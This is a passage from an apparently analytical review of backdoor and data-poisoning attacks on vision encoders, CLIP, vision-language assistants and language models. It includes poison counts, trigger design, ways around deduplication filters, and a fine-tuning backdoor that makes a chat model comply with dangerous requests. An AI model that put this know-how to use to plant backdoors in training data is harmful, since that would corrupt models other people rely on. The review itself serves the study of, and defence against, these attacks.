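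BadEncoder, by Jia, Liu and Gong (2021), assumes an attacker with much more control. The attacker continues training a clean pretrained encoder and offers the altered version to others. The attacker needs a collection of unlabelled images and a few pictures of the desired class from the internet, but no access to the data or training of the later classifier. The success rates of 94% to 98% on ImageNet-100 apply to an attacker with that control, not to someone who can only post pictures for a scraper to find.

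The same caution applies to an attack by a different Zhang and colleagues (2024), which uses an imperceptible trigger. Chen and colleagues class it with the attacks on pretrained encoders, so an attacker might not be able to plant the trigger just by publishing images, even though people cannot see it.

BadEncoder leaves clear traces in feature space. In *Distribution Preserving Backdoor Attack in Self-supervised Learning*, Tao, Wang and colleagues found that the embeddings of triggered images had an average similarity of 0.99 to one another, compared with 0.27 for clean images. The triggered embeddings also lay far from the clean ones, as measured by Wasserstein distance, which is how far the points of one set would have to move on average to match another. This distance was 0.107 between triggered and clean images, compared with 0.0075 between two random sets of clean images.

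Their own attack, DRUPE, adds terms to the attacker's training objective to remove these traces. One term reduces the distance between the triggered and clean embeddings. Computing that distance directly in hundreds of dimensions takes a lot of computation, so the attacker projects the embeddings onto lines, where sorting is enough to match triggered points to clean ones. Suppose that on one line the clean embeddings are at 0, 1 and 2 and the triggered ones are all at 5. The average distance between matched points is 4. Moving all the triggered points to 1 would reduce it to 0.67, but they would still be suspiciously close together. Spreading them over 0, 1 and 2 reduces the distance to zero.

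DRUPE therefore also spreads the triggered images over the region that the desired class normally occupies. It keeps the clean embeddings as tightly grouped as before, because training could otherwise bring the triggered and clean embeddings closer by scattering the clean ones, which would damage the encoder. Tao and colleagues report that DRUPE reduces the distance between triggered and clean embeddings tenfold and the similarity among triggered images threefold, with about the same success rate as earlier attacks.

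### Context, entanglement or suppression

Researchers have offered three explanations of how an encoder trained without labels learns to connect a trigger with a class. Saha and colleagues propose that the trigger helps the encoder match views of the same image and becomes part of the class's usual context. Li and colleagues argue that matching views entangles the trigger's features with those of the class. Chen and colleagues add that a strong backdoor must also suppress the features of everything else in the image.

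In Saha and colleagues' control experiment, the backdoor almost vanished when the trigger appeared in only one of the two views. Since then, the evidence that the trigger's context matters has grown. Wang and colleagues compared methods of selecting images to poison while keeping the trigger and the number of poisoned images the same, so the trigger was equally useful for matching views. The attack failed when the images came from many classes and succeeded when nearly all came from one. The trigger therefore has to occur consistently with the same kind of content, as well as being easy to match. The comparison isn't perfect, because a mixed selection also contains fewer triggered images of any one class.

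Li and colleagues support entanglement with a calculation. They model the embedding of a triggered image $x_*$ as a weighted average of the picture's features and the trigger's:

$$f(x_*) = (1-\alpha)\,f(x) + \alpha\,f(r)$$

Here $r$ is the trigger and $\alpha$, between 0 and 1, is its weight. Multiplying the embeddings of two such views gives one term for the match between the pictures, one for the match between the triggers, and a cross term in which each picture meets the other view's trigger. Training raises the whole product, so it should also raise the cross term and pull the trigger towards the class. From this they derive a lower limit on the expected similarity between a triggered image of another class and a clean image of the desired class:

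$$\alpha - \frac{\epsilon}{2(1-\alpha)}$$

where $\epsilon$ is the amount by which matching views fall short of a perfect match. For $\epsilon = 0.1$, the limit is 0.14 at $\alpha = 0.2$, 0.55 at $\alpha = 0.8$ and −0.05 at $\alpha = 0.95$. A trigger of medium strength should thus work best, because a very strong one drowns out the features of the class.

The proof uses the dot product of the weighted averages, but contrastive losses use cosine similarity, which ignores vector length. If the picture's features are $(1, 0)$, the trigger's are $(0, 1)$ and $\alpha = 0.5$, both views lie at $(0.5, 0.5)$ and match perfectly, even though the trigger and the class are at right angles and so not entangled. Matching views may encourage entanglement, but the proof does not show that entanglement is necessary. A falling lower bound also doesn't show that the similarity itself falls.

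An experiment by Li and colleagues fits the prediction. They took 1,000 triggered images from CIFAR-10, found the 100 nearest clean embeddings for each, and measured what share belonged to the attacker's target class. As they strengthened the trigger in both training and testing, this share rose from 0 to 100% and then fell back to 0. The attack success rate also rose and fell, but at slightly higher trigger strengths. In supervised training, it rose to about 100% and stayed there.

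Part of this agreement is unavoidable, because a classifier trained on clean embeddings will usually assign a triggered image to the desired class only if its embedding is near that class. The experiment shows where successful triggers end up, as Saha and colleagues' plot of the embeddings did, more than why they end up there.

Context and entanglement mostly describe the same process, but they differ on pairs in which only one view has the trigger. Li and colleagues' formula contains a cross term for these pairs too, so they should also plant a backdoor, but they hardly did in Saha and colleagues' control. This is probably because the formula treats $\alpha$ as fixed, whereas an encoder can learn to ignore the trigger and so reduce its weight.

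In the control, both views came from the same picture of a dog, so the encoder could match them by the dog and ignore a patch that appeared in only one. Noisy Alignment also depends on pairs in which only one crop has the trigger, but the two halves of its pictures have no content in common, so the trigger is the only feature of the unrelated half that reliably predicts the other. Consistent with this, the attack's success rate fell below 1% when Chen and colleagues trained without random cropping.

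To test suppression, they assumed an attacker who could choose the training pairs and always matched a triggered image with an unrelated clean image of the desired class. With the ordinary contrastive loss, the attack had success rates of 96% to 98% on ImageNet-100. During training, the part of the triggered embeddings perpendicular to the desired class's direction shrank. But for a vector of fixed length, moving towards one direction is the same as shrinking the perpendicular part, so this measurement cannot separate suppression from a stronger link to the class.

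A small test on CLIP by Chen and colleagues is easier to interpret because it changes only the poisoned images. They gave triggered images captions naming the desired class. The attack succeeded 87% of the time when the images showed that class and 100% of the time when they showed something else. Suppression predicts this difference, since only the unrelated images require the encoder to override their content. In another of their CLIP tests, however, poisons made by Saha and colleagues' method succeeded 99.9% of the time, while the two-part images of Noisy Alignment succeeded only 91% of the time.

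Suppression is best understood as adding to the other two accounts. Context can explain why the trigger gets linked to a class, and suppression can explain why that link so often fails to outweigh the object in a test image. A backdoor doesn't need to suppress all of an image's other features, however. BadEncoder gave all triggered images nearly identical representations, but Tao and colleagues' DRUPE worked about as well while keeping the representations much more varied. The encoder has to discard the features that would place an image in another class, but it can keep many of the rest.

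## Poisoned image-caption pairs

With captions, the attacker again controls something close to a label, so the poisoned images no longer have to show the desired class. Whoever posts an image on the web usually also writes the accompanying text. An attacker can post a photograph of a ship with a caption about basketball, and no reviewer compares the two before training.

Carlini and Terzis released the first study of poisoning and backdoor attacks on image-caption training in June 2021, and the machine-learning conference ICLR published it in 2022. They adapted known methods and claimed no new technical ideas. Their poisons are dirty-label, like those of BadNets, but use a misleading caption instead of a wrong label. They wanted the attack to work with far fewer poisoned examples, because they estimated that the poisoning rates of earlier supervised attacks would require altering a million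 images in CLIP's training data, which they considered unrealistic.

### One image with many captions

The targeted attack needs no optimisation. Let $x'$ be the target image and $C$ a set of captions that mention the desired class. The attacker publishes the image once with each caption:

$$P = \{(x', c) : c \in C\}$$

Carlini and Terzis collected captions in two ways. The simpler was to search the training data for every caption containing the name of the desired class. Some of these captions fit badly, such as "basketball hoop with no net on side of rural home", but most were good enough for the attack to work. The other was to use the 80 sentences from which CLIP builds its zero-shot classifier, such as "a photo of a basketball". This method requires the attacker to know how people will later use the model.

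Trainers often remove exact duplicates, which could eliminate most copies of the target image. Carlini and Terzis got around this by adding faint noise to the copies or changing a few words in the captions, and they report that neither change weakened the attack. They argue that such filters were designed to clean up noisy data, not to stop an attacker.

The captions have to vary because CLIP trains two encoders. In supervised training the labels are fixed, so a network can fit a mislabelled image only by changing how it classifies the image. CLIP can fit a mismatched pair by moving the image's embedding towards the caption's, the caption's towards the image's, or both. If only the caption's embedding moves, the attacker gains little, because the ship's embedding stays among those of other ships and a linear probe still classifies it as a ship.

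Suppose the attacker pairs the ship with 30 copies of one caption. Each pass through the data then pulls the image and the caption towards each other 30 times. With 30 different captions about basketball, the image still gets 30 pulls towards basketball, but each caption gets only one towards the ship. Real pictures of basketball in the clean data also help the attacker by pulling captions about basketball back to their usual place. This count is only a rough guide, since an encoder uses the same weights for every input and one update can move many embeddings. But it fits Carlini and Terzis's argument that changing one image's embedding is simpler than changing the embeddings of a set of sentences.

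For the main tests, they trained CLIP models with a ResNet-50 image encoder on Conceptual Captions, a set of 3 million captioned images from the web. They drew each target image at random from the validation images and each desired class at random from ImageNet's 1,000 classes. Across 32 trained models, three poisoned pairs (0.0001% of the data) made the zero-shot classifier assign the target image to the desired class 40% of the time, compared with 0.1% for random guessing. Linear probes trained on 50,000 labelled ImageNet images were vulnerable exactly when the zero-shot classifier was.

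Carlini and Terzis also attacked models trained on 15 million captioned photographs from the YFCC dataset. Inserting 15 poisoned pairs, again 0.0001% of the data, succeeded 20% of the time. They conclude that the larger dataset is not much harder to poison, although the attack used five times as many poisoned pairs and succeeded half as often.

They point out that Carlini's earlier attack on semi-supervised learning needed a poisoning rate 1,000 times as high as the attack on Conceptual Captions did. The difference in absolute numbers is much smaller, about 50 poisons compared with three.

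### Adding a patch

For a backdoor, the attacker pastes the trigger onto many different images and gives each one a caption that names the desired class. As in BadNets, the model can fit all the poisons just by learning to detect the trigger. Carlini and Terzis used a 16 × 16 pixel black-and-white checkerboard on 224 × 224 images, covering about 0.5% of each image. They always put it in the upper left corner, both in training and at test time. All the captions came from the training data, so this attacker did not need to know the zero-shot sentences.

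With 300 of the 3 million pairs in Conceptual Captions poisoned (0.01%), the attack succeeded about 50% of the time in zero-shot classification, again over 32 models. Neither this attack nor the targeted one significantly reduced zero-shot accuracy on clean images.

Saha and colleagues' attack on MoCo v2 succeeded on only 9% of triggered images, with about twice as many poisons in a much smaller dataset. The two experiments differ too much for a direct comparison, but captions give the attacker a clear advantage. Pairing a patched picture of a ship with a caption about basketball trains the encoder to associate the patch with basketball despite the ship. Saha's poisons could not teach this because they were pictures of the desired class.

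### Measuring a backdoor without a classifier

Training one model on Conceptual Captions took about 100 GPU-hours. Each model can hold only one backdoor, so a backdoor test needs a new set of models for every setting, and testing three poisoning rates took about 10,000 GPU-hours. Carlini and Terzis therefore introduced the backdoor z-score, a less noisy measure that needed only eight models per setting.

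The score compares the embeddings of two kinds of image pair. Let $f$ be the image encoder, $u$ and $v$ two random images, and $u \oplus r$ the image $u$ with the trigger $r$ pasted on it. The z-score is the increase in average similarity that the trigger causes, in units of the normal spread:

$$z = \frac{\mathrm{mean}\,\langle f(u \oplus r), f(v \oplus r)\rangle - \mathrm{mean}\,\langle f(u), f(v)\rangle}{\text{standard deviation of } \langle f(u), f(v)\rangle}$$

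In one backdoored model, random clean images had a typical similarity of 0.1, and images with the trigger had a similarity of 0.78. Carlini and Terzis describe this as a difference of five standard deviations, which implies a standard deviation of about 0.14.

The formula printed in the paper divides by the variance, which would give this model a score of about 37. The scores quoted in the text stay below 6, so Carlini and Terzis almost certainly divided by the standard deviation and the printed formula contains an error. Anyone who reimplements the measure from the formula will get much larger scores.

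The z-score measures how similar triggered images are to one another, but not how similar they are to the desired class. Carlini and Terzis justify the metric by showing that the more similar two ImageNet images are in feature space, the more likely they are to belong to the same class. A high score therefore suggests that a classifier will give most triggered images the same label, though not necessarily the one the attacker wants.

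They used this measure to test where to put the patch. They expected a fixed position to work better than a random one, because a pattern that always appears in the same place is easier to learn. This was true for small numbers of poisons. With 75 poisoned pairs (0.0025%), a patch in a fixed corner gave a z-score of 2.5, and a patch in random positions gave almost zero. Above about 300 poisons, random positions worked far better. Random placement also let the backdoor work wherever the patch appeared at test time, while a patch learned in one corner worked less well elsewhere.

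With 75 poisoned samples, a 2 × 2 pixel patch had no effect, a 4 × 4 patch was enough to plant a backdoor, and a 16 × 16 patch did significantly better. Larger patches brought no clear gain, and the score may have fallen at 32 × 32. Further tests of dataset size and model size bear on how the attack scales.

### Poisoned captions and text triggers

The captions that Carlini and Terzis found by searching for a class name were of uneven quality. In *ToxicTextCLIP*, Yao, Zhao and colleagues (2025) tried to improve them. They observed that a caption usually describes a background as well as an object, such as a rural home behind a basketball hoop, and that the background can pull the target image's embedding away from the desired class.

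To find the background, they delete a few words from the caption in every possible combination. They then pick the remainder $b$ that best fits the caption's own picture $x$ without describing the class:

$$\arg\max_b\ \big[\mathrm{sim}(g(b), f(x)) - \mathrm{sim}(g(b), \bar{g})\big]$$

Here $f$ and $g$ are the image and text encoders of a public CLIP model, and $\bar{g}$ is the average embedding of several sentences that name the class. The attacker ranks the original captions by how close their backgrounds are to $\bar{g}$. For basketball, the rural home would probably rank low, while a caption about a player attempting a dunk would rank high.

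Good captions can also be scarce. In a collection of a million captions, more than half of ImageNet's classes had too few good ones for an attack that uses only 30. Yao and colleagues therefore trained a text generator that writes variations on a well-ranked caption, using the caption and its picture as input. The attacker keeps the variations that share the fewest words.

The attack was tested on CLIP models pretrained on a million pairs from Conceptual Captions, with 35 poisoned captions for each of 24 target images (0.0035% of the data per image). It succeeded on 23 images, while mmPoison, an earlier attack that reuses existing captions, succeeded on 15. On a million pairs from YFCC, the new attack succeeded on 22 and mmPoison on 16. Removing either the ranking or the generator lowered the new attack's count on Conceptual Captions to 20 or 21, so each step seems to add a little, but 24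 images are too few to measure how much.

The gain also requires more effort from the attacker, who needs a substitute CLIP model and a trained text generator, whereas Carlini and Terzis's attacker needs only a text search. Neither attacker needs to know the trainer's model.

Yao and colleagues also planted backdoors with the trigger in the text. They paired pictures of boats with captions that described other things, and added the trigger to each caption. One trigger was a rare made-up word and another was the sentence "Please return high-quality results." After training, a search query that contains the trigger should bring up boats, whatever else it asks for. The captions vary while every picture shows the desired class, so the trigger is the only part of the text that predicts the picture. The patch attack has the reverse design, with varied pictures and captions that all name the desired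 class.

With 100 poisoned pairs (0.01%), the made-up word put a boat at the top of the results for 93% of triggered queries on Conceptual Captions and 71% on YFCC, compared with 0.4% without an attack. With the sentence as the trigger, the rates were 99% and 79%. The attack still worked for between 50% and 72% of queries when the captions were chosen at random instead of by the ranking.

Yao and colleagues point out that text triggers survive the resizing and compression that can damage a patch. But a text trigger works only if someone types it. An attacker who submits the query can use any trigger, but one who wants to affect other people's searches needs a phrase those people might type. They are more likely to type a polite sentence than a made-up word.

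All these models were trained on a million pairs, compared with CLIP's 400 million, and those trained on YFCC classified only 11% of clean test images correctly even without an attack. But the experiments start from random weights, so they test pretraining, unlike those in many later papers on CLIP.

### Optimised triggers

Liang, Jing and colleagues (2026), in *BadCLIP++*, replace the checkerboard with a small pattern that resembles a QR code. They use a clean CLIP model to adjust the pattern until images containing it have embeddings that are similar to each other and close to those of the desired class. People are used to seeing QR codes on posters and packaging, so the pattern looks less suspicious than a coloured patch. Liang and colleagues also insert a phrase about the desired class into the original caption, so the text still partly fits the picture.

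They start from OpenAI's trained CLIP and continue training it on 500,000 pairs from Conceptual Captions, of which 1,500 (0.3%) are poisoned. This rate is 30 times the one at which Carlini and Terzis succeeded half the time. The full method also adds terms to the training loss to make the backdoor last, which requires control of the training. Someone who only posts pictures could use the trigger and the captions but not these terms.

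In zero-shot classification, *BadCLIP++* succeeded on nearly every triggered image, but a plain patch reached 97% in the same comparison, so this result is weak evidence that the optimised trigger helps. The advantages of *BadCLIP++* appear mainly when someone reuses or retrains the model. Liang and colleagues support this with a mathematical argument that if triggered images lie very close to clean images of the target class, an update that improves the clean class tends to preserve the backdoor. The argument covers small steps near the poisoned weights, so it does not guarantee that a backdoor survives long retraining.

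### One backdoor in different uses

Carlini and Terzis found that a backdoor sometimes worked in zero-shot classification but not with a linear probe on the same encoder. They had no explanation for the difference and left it to future work. The difference matters to an attacker, who does not control how people use the encoder.

One possible reason is that the zero-shot classifier relies on sentences, while the probe relies on clean images. A backdoor could move an image towards a class's sentences without moving it towards the class's clean images.

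Suppose the three numbers in an embedding represent banana features, ship features and something that appears only in text. Clean banana images lie at $(1, 0, 0)$ and clean ship images at $(0, 1, 0)$. The sentence for "banana" lies at $(0.6, 0, 0.8)$ and the sentence for "ship" at $(0, 1, 0)$. If the trigger moves a ship image to $(0, 0.6, 0.8)$, its similarity is 0.64 to the banana sentence and 0.6 to the ship sentence, so the zero-shot classifier outputs "banana". A linear probe ignores the third number because it is zero for every clean image. The probe therefore compares the banana value of 0 with the ship value of 0.6 and outputs "ship".

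Measurements by Liang and colleagues suggest that such cases are common. They tested 12 earlier attacks under both kinds of classifier. In zero-shot use, eight succeeded on more than 85% of triggered images. With a linear probe trained on ImageNet, seven of those eight fell below 2%, and the plain patch dropped from 97% to 0.2%. Only BadCLIP, a 2024 attack by the same group, kept most of its success, and *BadCLIP++* did somewhat better.

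This partly fits the geometric explanation, because *BadCLIP++* pulls triggered images towards clean images of the desired class. But BadEncoder also pulls them towards a picture of the class, and it succeeded only about 1% of the time with the ImageNet probe, so distance to clean images of the class does not fully explain the results. In Chen and colleagues' tests on ImageNet-100, BadEncoder had succeeded on over 90% of images against encoders trained without captions.

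*Beyond Native Success* (Xiang, Yang and Jiang, June 2026) found the opposite for linear classifiers. Xiang and colleagues reproduced five published backdoors in CLIP, froze each poisoned model and varied only how it was used. Their version of Carlini and Terzis's attack succeeded on practically every triggered image, both in zero-shot classification and with a linear classifier trained on frozen image embeddings. In a search task that matches images with text, its success rate was 0.01%.

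They also exchanged the model's two encoders for clean ones, one at a time. The table gives the share of triggered images that the zero-shot classifier assigned to the desired class:

| Image encoder | Text encoder | Desired class |
|---|---|---|
| Clean | Clean | 9.9% |
| Poisoned | Clean | 99.99% |
| Clean | Poisoned | 9.9% |
| Poisoned | Poisoned | 100% |

The test used CIFAR-10, which has ten classes, so about 10% means that the trigger had no effect. The backdoor was entirely in the image encoder, as Carlini and Terzis had intended when they varied the captions. The exchange confirms this more directly than their success rates could.

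Xiang and colleagues conclude that a backdoor's success in its original test does not predict the risk in other uses. Their results support this, but the low figure for search does not show that comparing images with text is safe in general. Zero-shot classification also compares images with text, and the attack succeeded there every time. The outcome must also depend on details of the task, such as the number of candidates and what counts as success.

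The choice of data may explain why the linear classifiers behaved so differently in the two papers. The audit worked mainly with CIFAR-10, and its poisoned models classified about 98% of clean CIFAR-10 images correctly, so their embeddings separated the ten classes unusually well. Liang and colleagues trained on varied web captions, and their plain patch reached 23% with a linear classifier for CIFAR-10, more than with one for ImageNet's 1,000 classes but far below the audit's figure. Both groups started from OpenAI's trained weights, so neither result establishes how linear classifiers would behave on models poisoned from the start of pretraining.

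Xiang and colleagues found that the poisoned captions from *ToxicTextCLIP* did not make the text encoder respond reliably to a trigger, but this finding calls for more caution because the attack barely worked when they reproduced its original test. The desired result appeared among the top five for only 7.5% of triggered queries, and for 21.5% after they searched for better settings. Yao and colleagues had reported more than 90% for models trained from scratch. The attack may be hard to plant in a model that is already trained, but the audit provides little evidence about what a successfully planted text backdoor would do.

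To show that a text encoder can carry a backdoor, Xiang and colleagues inserted one by changing the encoder's weights directly. In searches of ordinary photographs, the attacker's choice ranked first 52.5 percentage points more often when the query included the trigger. An attacker can do this only by distributing the altered model, not by posting captions.

### Assistants that read images

When Carlini and Terzis published their attack, they knew of no security-critical system that used encoders like CLIP. Such encoders have since become a standard part of assistants that answer questions about pictures. In LLaVA, a typical and openly available assistant, a CLIP encoder turns the picture into 576 vectors, a small network converts these into a form that a language model can read, and the language model writes the answer. LLaVA's developers kept the encoder frozen while they trained the rest,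 so any backdoor in it would remain.

Liu and Zhang (2025), in *Stealthy Backdoor Attack in Self-Supervised Learning Vision Encoders*, tested this kind of inheritance. Their attack, BadVision, has two stages:

1. The attacker computes a faint noise pattern that moves the embedding of any picture towards that of one picture the attacker has chosen.
2. The attacker retrains the encoder so that pictures with this noise get almost the same embedding as the chosen picture, while clean pictures keep their old embeddings.

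An assistant built on the altered encoder then describes the chosen picture whenever the noise is present, and it can also answer questions about things that are not in the real image. Liu and Zhang report a success rate of over 99% on triggered images and a relative error of 77.6% across eight tests of visual understanding. They did not need to know which language model the assistant would use.

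These experiments show that an assistant can inherit a backdoor from its image encoder. Liu and Zhang planted the backdoor by editing the encoder's weights, so their results do not establish that an attacker could plant one by posting pictures. Their attacker resembles the one in BadNets who offers an altered network for download.

Liu and Zhang tried data poisoning for comparison, but it hardly worked for their purpose. They measured the similarity between triggered images and the picture the attacker had chosen. Poisoning in the style of Carlini and Terzis raised this similarity from 0.12 to 0.13 in one CLIP encoder and from 0.23 to 0.26 in another. They suggest that captions are too coarse. A caption can name a basketball in a picture, but it leaves out most of the colours, setting and layout. An assistant also receives a much more detailed output from the encoder than the short vector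 that CLIP matches with captions.

That test sets a harder goal than Carlini and Terzis had, since their attack aims to put a picture in a class and can succeed without matching any particular photograph. An assistant might call a triggered ship a basketball even if its encoder shows little similarity between the ship and one chosen picture of a basketball. The test does not rule this out because it measures only embeddings.

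Other researchers have attacked assistants during fine-tuning, when a developer adapts a trained model with a much smaller dataset. *Context-Shielded Backdoor Attack against Large Vision-Language Models* (2026) uses 6,000 captioned photographs, 300 of them (5%) poisoned. In its main experiments, the encoder and the language model stay frozen and only LLaVA's connecting network is trained. The backdoor must therefore be in that network, so a clean encoder does not protect against it. *Under the Skin* (2026) adds backdoors with text triggers to 13 public vision-language models by training a small set of additional weights.

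Poisoned training pairs can also link a trigger to the attacker's chosen output in more than one step. *Token by Token, Compromised* (2026) examines models that both read and generate images. The attacker, who can alter only the training data, pairs prompts containing a trigger with images containing a certain logo, and pairs those images with the text they want the model to produce. The logo connects the trigger to the text, although no single training pair contains both.

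The survey *Adversarial Attacks on Multimodal Large Language Models* (2026) gives the reuse of pretrained encoders and the reliance on web data as two reasons why poisoning is a greater risk for such assistants. The evidence for the first is stronger. Liu and Zhang's experiments show that an assistant can inherit an attack from an altered encoder, but the evidence about web data still comes mostly from much smaller CLIP models. A literature search up to October 2026 found no experiment that poisoned the pretraining data of a frontier-scale assistant and then tested its answers.

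## Poison counts, dataset size and access to web data

Carlini and Terzis planted a backdoor with 300 poisoned image-text pairs among 3 million. OpenAI trained CLIP on 400 million pairs, and the public LAION-5B collection lists about 5 billion. Whether the attack works at these scales depends on how many poisoned pairs a larger dataset requires and whether an outsider can insert that many.

There are two simple hypotheses about the number. If clean data dilutes the poisons, they have to make up a constant share of the dataset. If the model only has to meet the trigger often enough, a constant number will do. Starting from 300 poisons among 3 million pairs, the two hypotheses give very different figures:

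| Pairs in the dataset | Poisons needed at a constant share of 0.01% | Share that a constant 300 poisons make up |
|---|---|---|
| 3 million | 300 | 0.01% |
| 400 million | 40,000 | 0.000075% |
| 5 billion | 500,000 | 0.000006% |

One person could post 300 pictures, but half a million would take an organised campaign or control of many websites.

An attack's success could plausibly depend on either the fraction of the dataset that is poisoned or the absolute number of poisons. Each training step follows the average gradient of a batch, so rarer poisons have less influence on the average step. But clean images don't contain the trigger, so training on them does little to make the model unlearn it. Over 30 passes through the data, the model trains on each poison 30 times, whatever the size of the dataset. In a larger dataset, though, more clean updates come between one poison and the next,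 and these may overwrite some of what the model learned from the poisons.

### Smaller datasets and smaller models

Carlini and Terzis lacked the resources to train on larger datasets, so they tested the effect of size by cutting theirs down. They kept the number of poisons at 300 and trained on 50,000 to 3 million pairs, so the poisoning rate ranged from 0.6% down to 0.01%. The backdoor's strength, measured by its z-score, was about the same throughout. With 75 poisons, it stayed the same up to about a million pairs and fell at 2 and 3 million. They suggest that a dataset can grow without weakening the attack as long as the model has seen the poisons often enough.

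These results don't rule out a minimum share of poisons. The 75 poisons still worked at 0.0075% of a million pairs, but worked less well at 0.00375% of 2 million. The 300 poisons never fell below 0.01%. If poisons must make up about 0.0075% of the data, 300 would begin to fail at 4 million pairs, just beyond the largest dataset tested, and 400 million pairs would require 30,000. The tests show that adding poisons above the minimum helps little, but they don't show how the minimum grows with the dataset.

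At the same poisoning rate, the targeted attack succeeded less often on YFCC than on the smaller Conceptual Captions. If success depended only on the poisoned share of the data, the attack would have succeeded equally often on both. But the two datasets also differ in their images and captions, so size may not be the reason.

Larger models were easier to attack. Carlini and Terzis failed to plant a backdoor in any model with 1 million parameters. With 5 million parameters, the z-score was 5.4 in one model and 0.3 in another. With 30 million, it was always between 5.1 and 5.9. Trainers usually combine larger datasets with larger models, so the increase in model size may offset some of the dilution caused by the larger dataset.

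### Text models with up to 13 billion parameters

Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) ran the largest test of whether attacks need a constant number of poisoned samples as datasets grow, in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-Constant Number of Poison Samples*. They trained language models with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion parameters from random weights. Each model read about 20 tokens (words or pieces of words) per parameter, a standard ratio for using computing power efficiently. To vary the amount of data independently of model size, they also trained the two smaller sizes on half and twice that amount. They put 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents into the training text and repeated every combination three times, for 72 models in total.

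Each poisoned document began with up to 1,000 characters of ordinary text, followed by a trigger phrase and then several hundred random tokens. The backdoor was meant to make the model write gibberish after the trigger and behave normally otherwise. Souly and colleagues measured it by perplexity, which is high for text that is hard to predict, such as gibberish, and counted a rise of more than 50 as a success.

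The attack failed with 100 poisoned documents, but 250 raised perplexity by more than 200 at every model size, even though the 13-billion-parameter model was trained on over 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. The 250 documents contained about 420,000 tokens, which was 0.0035% of the training text for the smallest model and 0.00016% for the largest. The backdoor appeared at a similar stage of training in every model, after a similar number of poisoned documents.

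The growth in model size may account for part of this, since Souly and colleagues note that larger models learn from fewer examples, which could offset some of the dilution from the extra text. The runs that changed only the amount of text covered a fourfold range, so they provide much weaker evidence about the effect of data alone than they would if they had covered the full twentyfold range.

Souly and colleagues also tested a model with 6.9 billion parameters from Pythia, an open family of language models. They resumed its training from the halfway point and taught it to switch from English to German after a trigger. They varied the poisoning rate from 0.1% to 5%, and success again depended mainly on the number of poisoned examples the model had trained on. Packing many poisoned examples into one batch made each less effective. The researchers suspect that the model needs a certain number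 of separate updates to learn the behaviour, and that a crowded batch uses up many poisoned examples in a single update.

They then trained these models for at least 1,700 more steps on clean text. The backdoor's success rate slowly fell from nearly 100%, and how fast it fell depended on how they had mixed in the poisons. They tested only three mixtures, so they draw no conclusion about which kind makes the backdoor last longest.

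Souly and colleagues chose gibberish and a change of language as backdoor behaviours because both are mostly harmless and can be measured during pretraining. They tested a harmful backdoor only in fine-tuning, where it made Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct comply with dangerous requests that it would otherwise refuse. Success again depended mainly on the number of poisoned examples, even when the number of clean examples increased from 1,000 to 100,000. They did not test whether a backdoor from pretraining survives the safety training that developers apply before release, or whether more complex behaviours need more poisoned examples.

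### Two theories from 2026

Halder, Dey and Pehlevan (2026), in *A Solvable Theory of Pre-Training Data Poisoning*, ask how much poison harms a model's general performance. They trained language models with a share $\varepsilon$ of corrupted text and measured the relative rise in perplexity on clean text, $\Delta$. It roughly followed a power law:

$$\Delta \approx C\,\varepsilon^a$$

The exponent $a$ was not a whole number, and it changed with model size and during training. This is surprising because simple theories give $a = 2$. In these theories, a small share of poison moves the weights by a distance proportional to $\varepsilon$, and near a smooth minimum the loss rises with the square of that distance.

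To explain other exponents, Halder and colleagues solve a simplified linear model in which each training example informs only one weight. Clean examples vary greatly in size, and the chance that one exceeds $t$ is $t^{-q}$. The trainer limits the influence of any example to a cap $\tau$. A low cap throws away information from rare, large examples, and a high cap gives the poisons more influence, so the best cap depends on the share of poison. There are two cases:

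- If each weight has only a few clean examples, the damage is roughly $K\tau^{-q} + C\varepsilon\tau^2$. With the best cap, it grows as $\varepsilon^{q/(q+2)}$.
- If each weight has plenty of clean examples, the damage is roughly $(A\tau^{-(q-1)} + B\varepsilon\tau)^2$. With the best cap, it grows as $\varepsilon^{2-2/q}$.

For $q = 2$ the exponents are 0.5 and 1, so cutting the share of poison by a factor of 100 reduces the damage by a factor of 10 in the first case and 100 in the second. When data is scarce, poison reaches only a few weights, but almost no clean examples offset it there. With plentiful data, some poison reaches every weight, but the clean examples outweigh it.

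In this theory, damage depends on the poisoned share of the dataset, so a constant number of poisons does less general harm as the dataset grows. This is compatible with the results of Souly and colleagues, who measured behaviour on inputs with a trigger. If both hold, a backdoor planted with a constant number of poisons would become harder to notice in larger training runs. The scarce-data case also suggests why clean data might fail to dilute a trigger. A trigger resembles a weight that no clean example informs, so clean data does not counteract the poison. This is only an analogy, because Halder and colleagues did not model backdoors, and they describe the link from their linear model to real language models as an open question.

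Seddik and Seddik (2026), in *Why Backdooring Neural Networks is so Easy?*, do model a backdoor. The attacker takes a share $\pi$ of the examples in one class, adds a trigger of strength $\alpha$ and changes their labels to the other class. The classifier is a single artificial neuron with a linear and a quadratic part:

$$f(x) = w\cdot x + \frac{\beta}{2}(u\cdot x)^2 + c$$

The linear part learns to respond to the trigger in proportion to $\pi\alpha$. A triggered test input then activates that response in proportion to $\alpha$, so the effect grows as $\pi\alpha^2$. If the direction $u$ has adapted to the trigger, both steps involve $\alpha^2$, and the effect grows as $\pi\alpha^4$. The attacker therefore needs a trigger strength proportional to $\pi^{-1/2}$ against a model with fixed features, but only $\pi^{-1/4}$ against one that learns its features. In small experiments on MNIST, Fashion-MNIST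 and CIFAR-10, a weaker trigger was also enough against networks that learned features, at every poisoning rate.

Spreading 300 poisons over 400 million pairs instead of 3 million cuts their share 133-fold. By these formulas, the trigger would have to be 11.5 times as strong to compensate with fixed features, and 3.4 times as strong with learned ones. Seddik and Seddik describe their theory as consistent with the finding that the number of poisons needed in language models is nearly constant, but it supports that finding only loosely. For a trigger of fixed strength, the formula still requires a constant share of poisons. It also assumes unlimited training data, so it doesn't include the number of poisons. The theory can explain why dilution hurts an attacker less than a linear model would suggest, but not why dilution would stop mattering.

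### From text to captioned images

The text experiments show that the number of poisons an attacker needs does not have to grow with the dataset, so a trainer cannot rely on size for protection. They don't show how many poisons an image-caption model needs. A text trigger is the same string every time, while an image trigger appears on varied pictures, and resizing or cropping can alter it. The text backdoor succeeds if the model produces any gibberish, but an image backdoor has to outweigh the object in the picture and move the embedding to one particular class. Contrastive training also compares each image-caption pair with the rest of its batch, which ordinary language-model training does not do.

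For captioned images, the number of poisons needed may well stay constant as the dataset grows, and the 300-poison tests are consistent with this. Confirming it would require training CLIP models on, say, 3, 30 and 300 million pairs with the same backdoor poisons. Neither Carlini and Terzis nor Souly and colleagues did this.

### Links whose contents change

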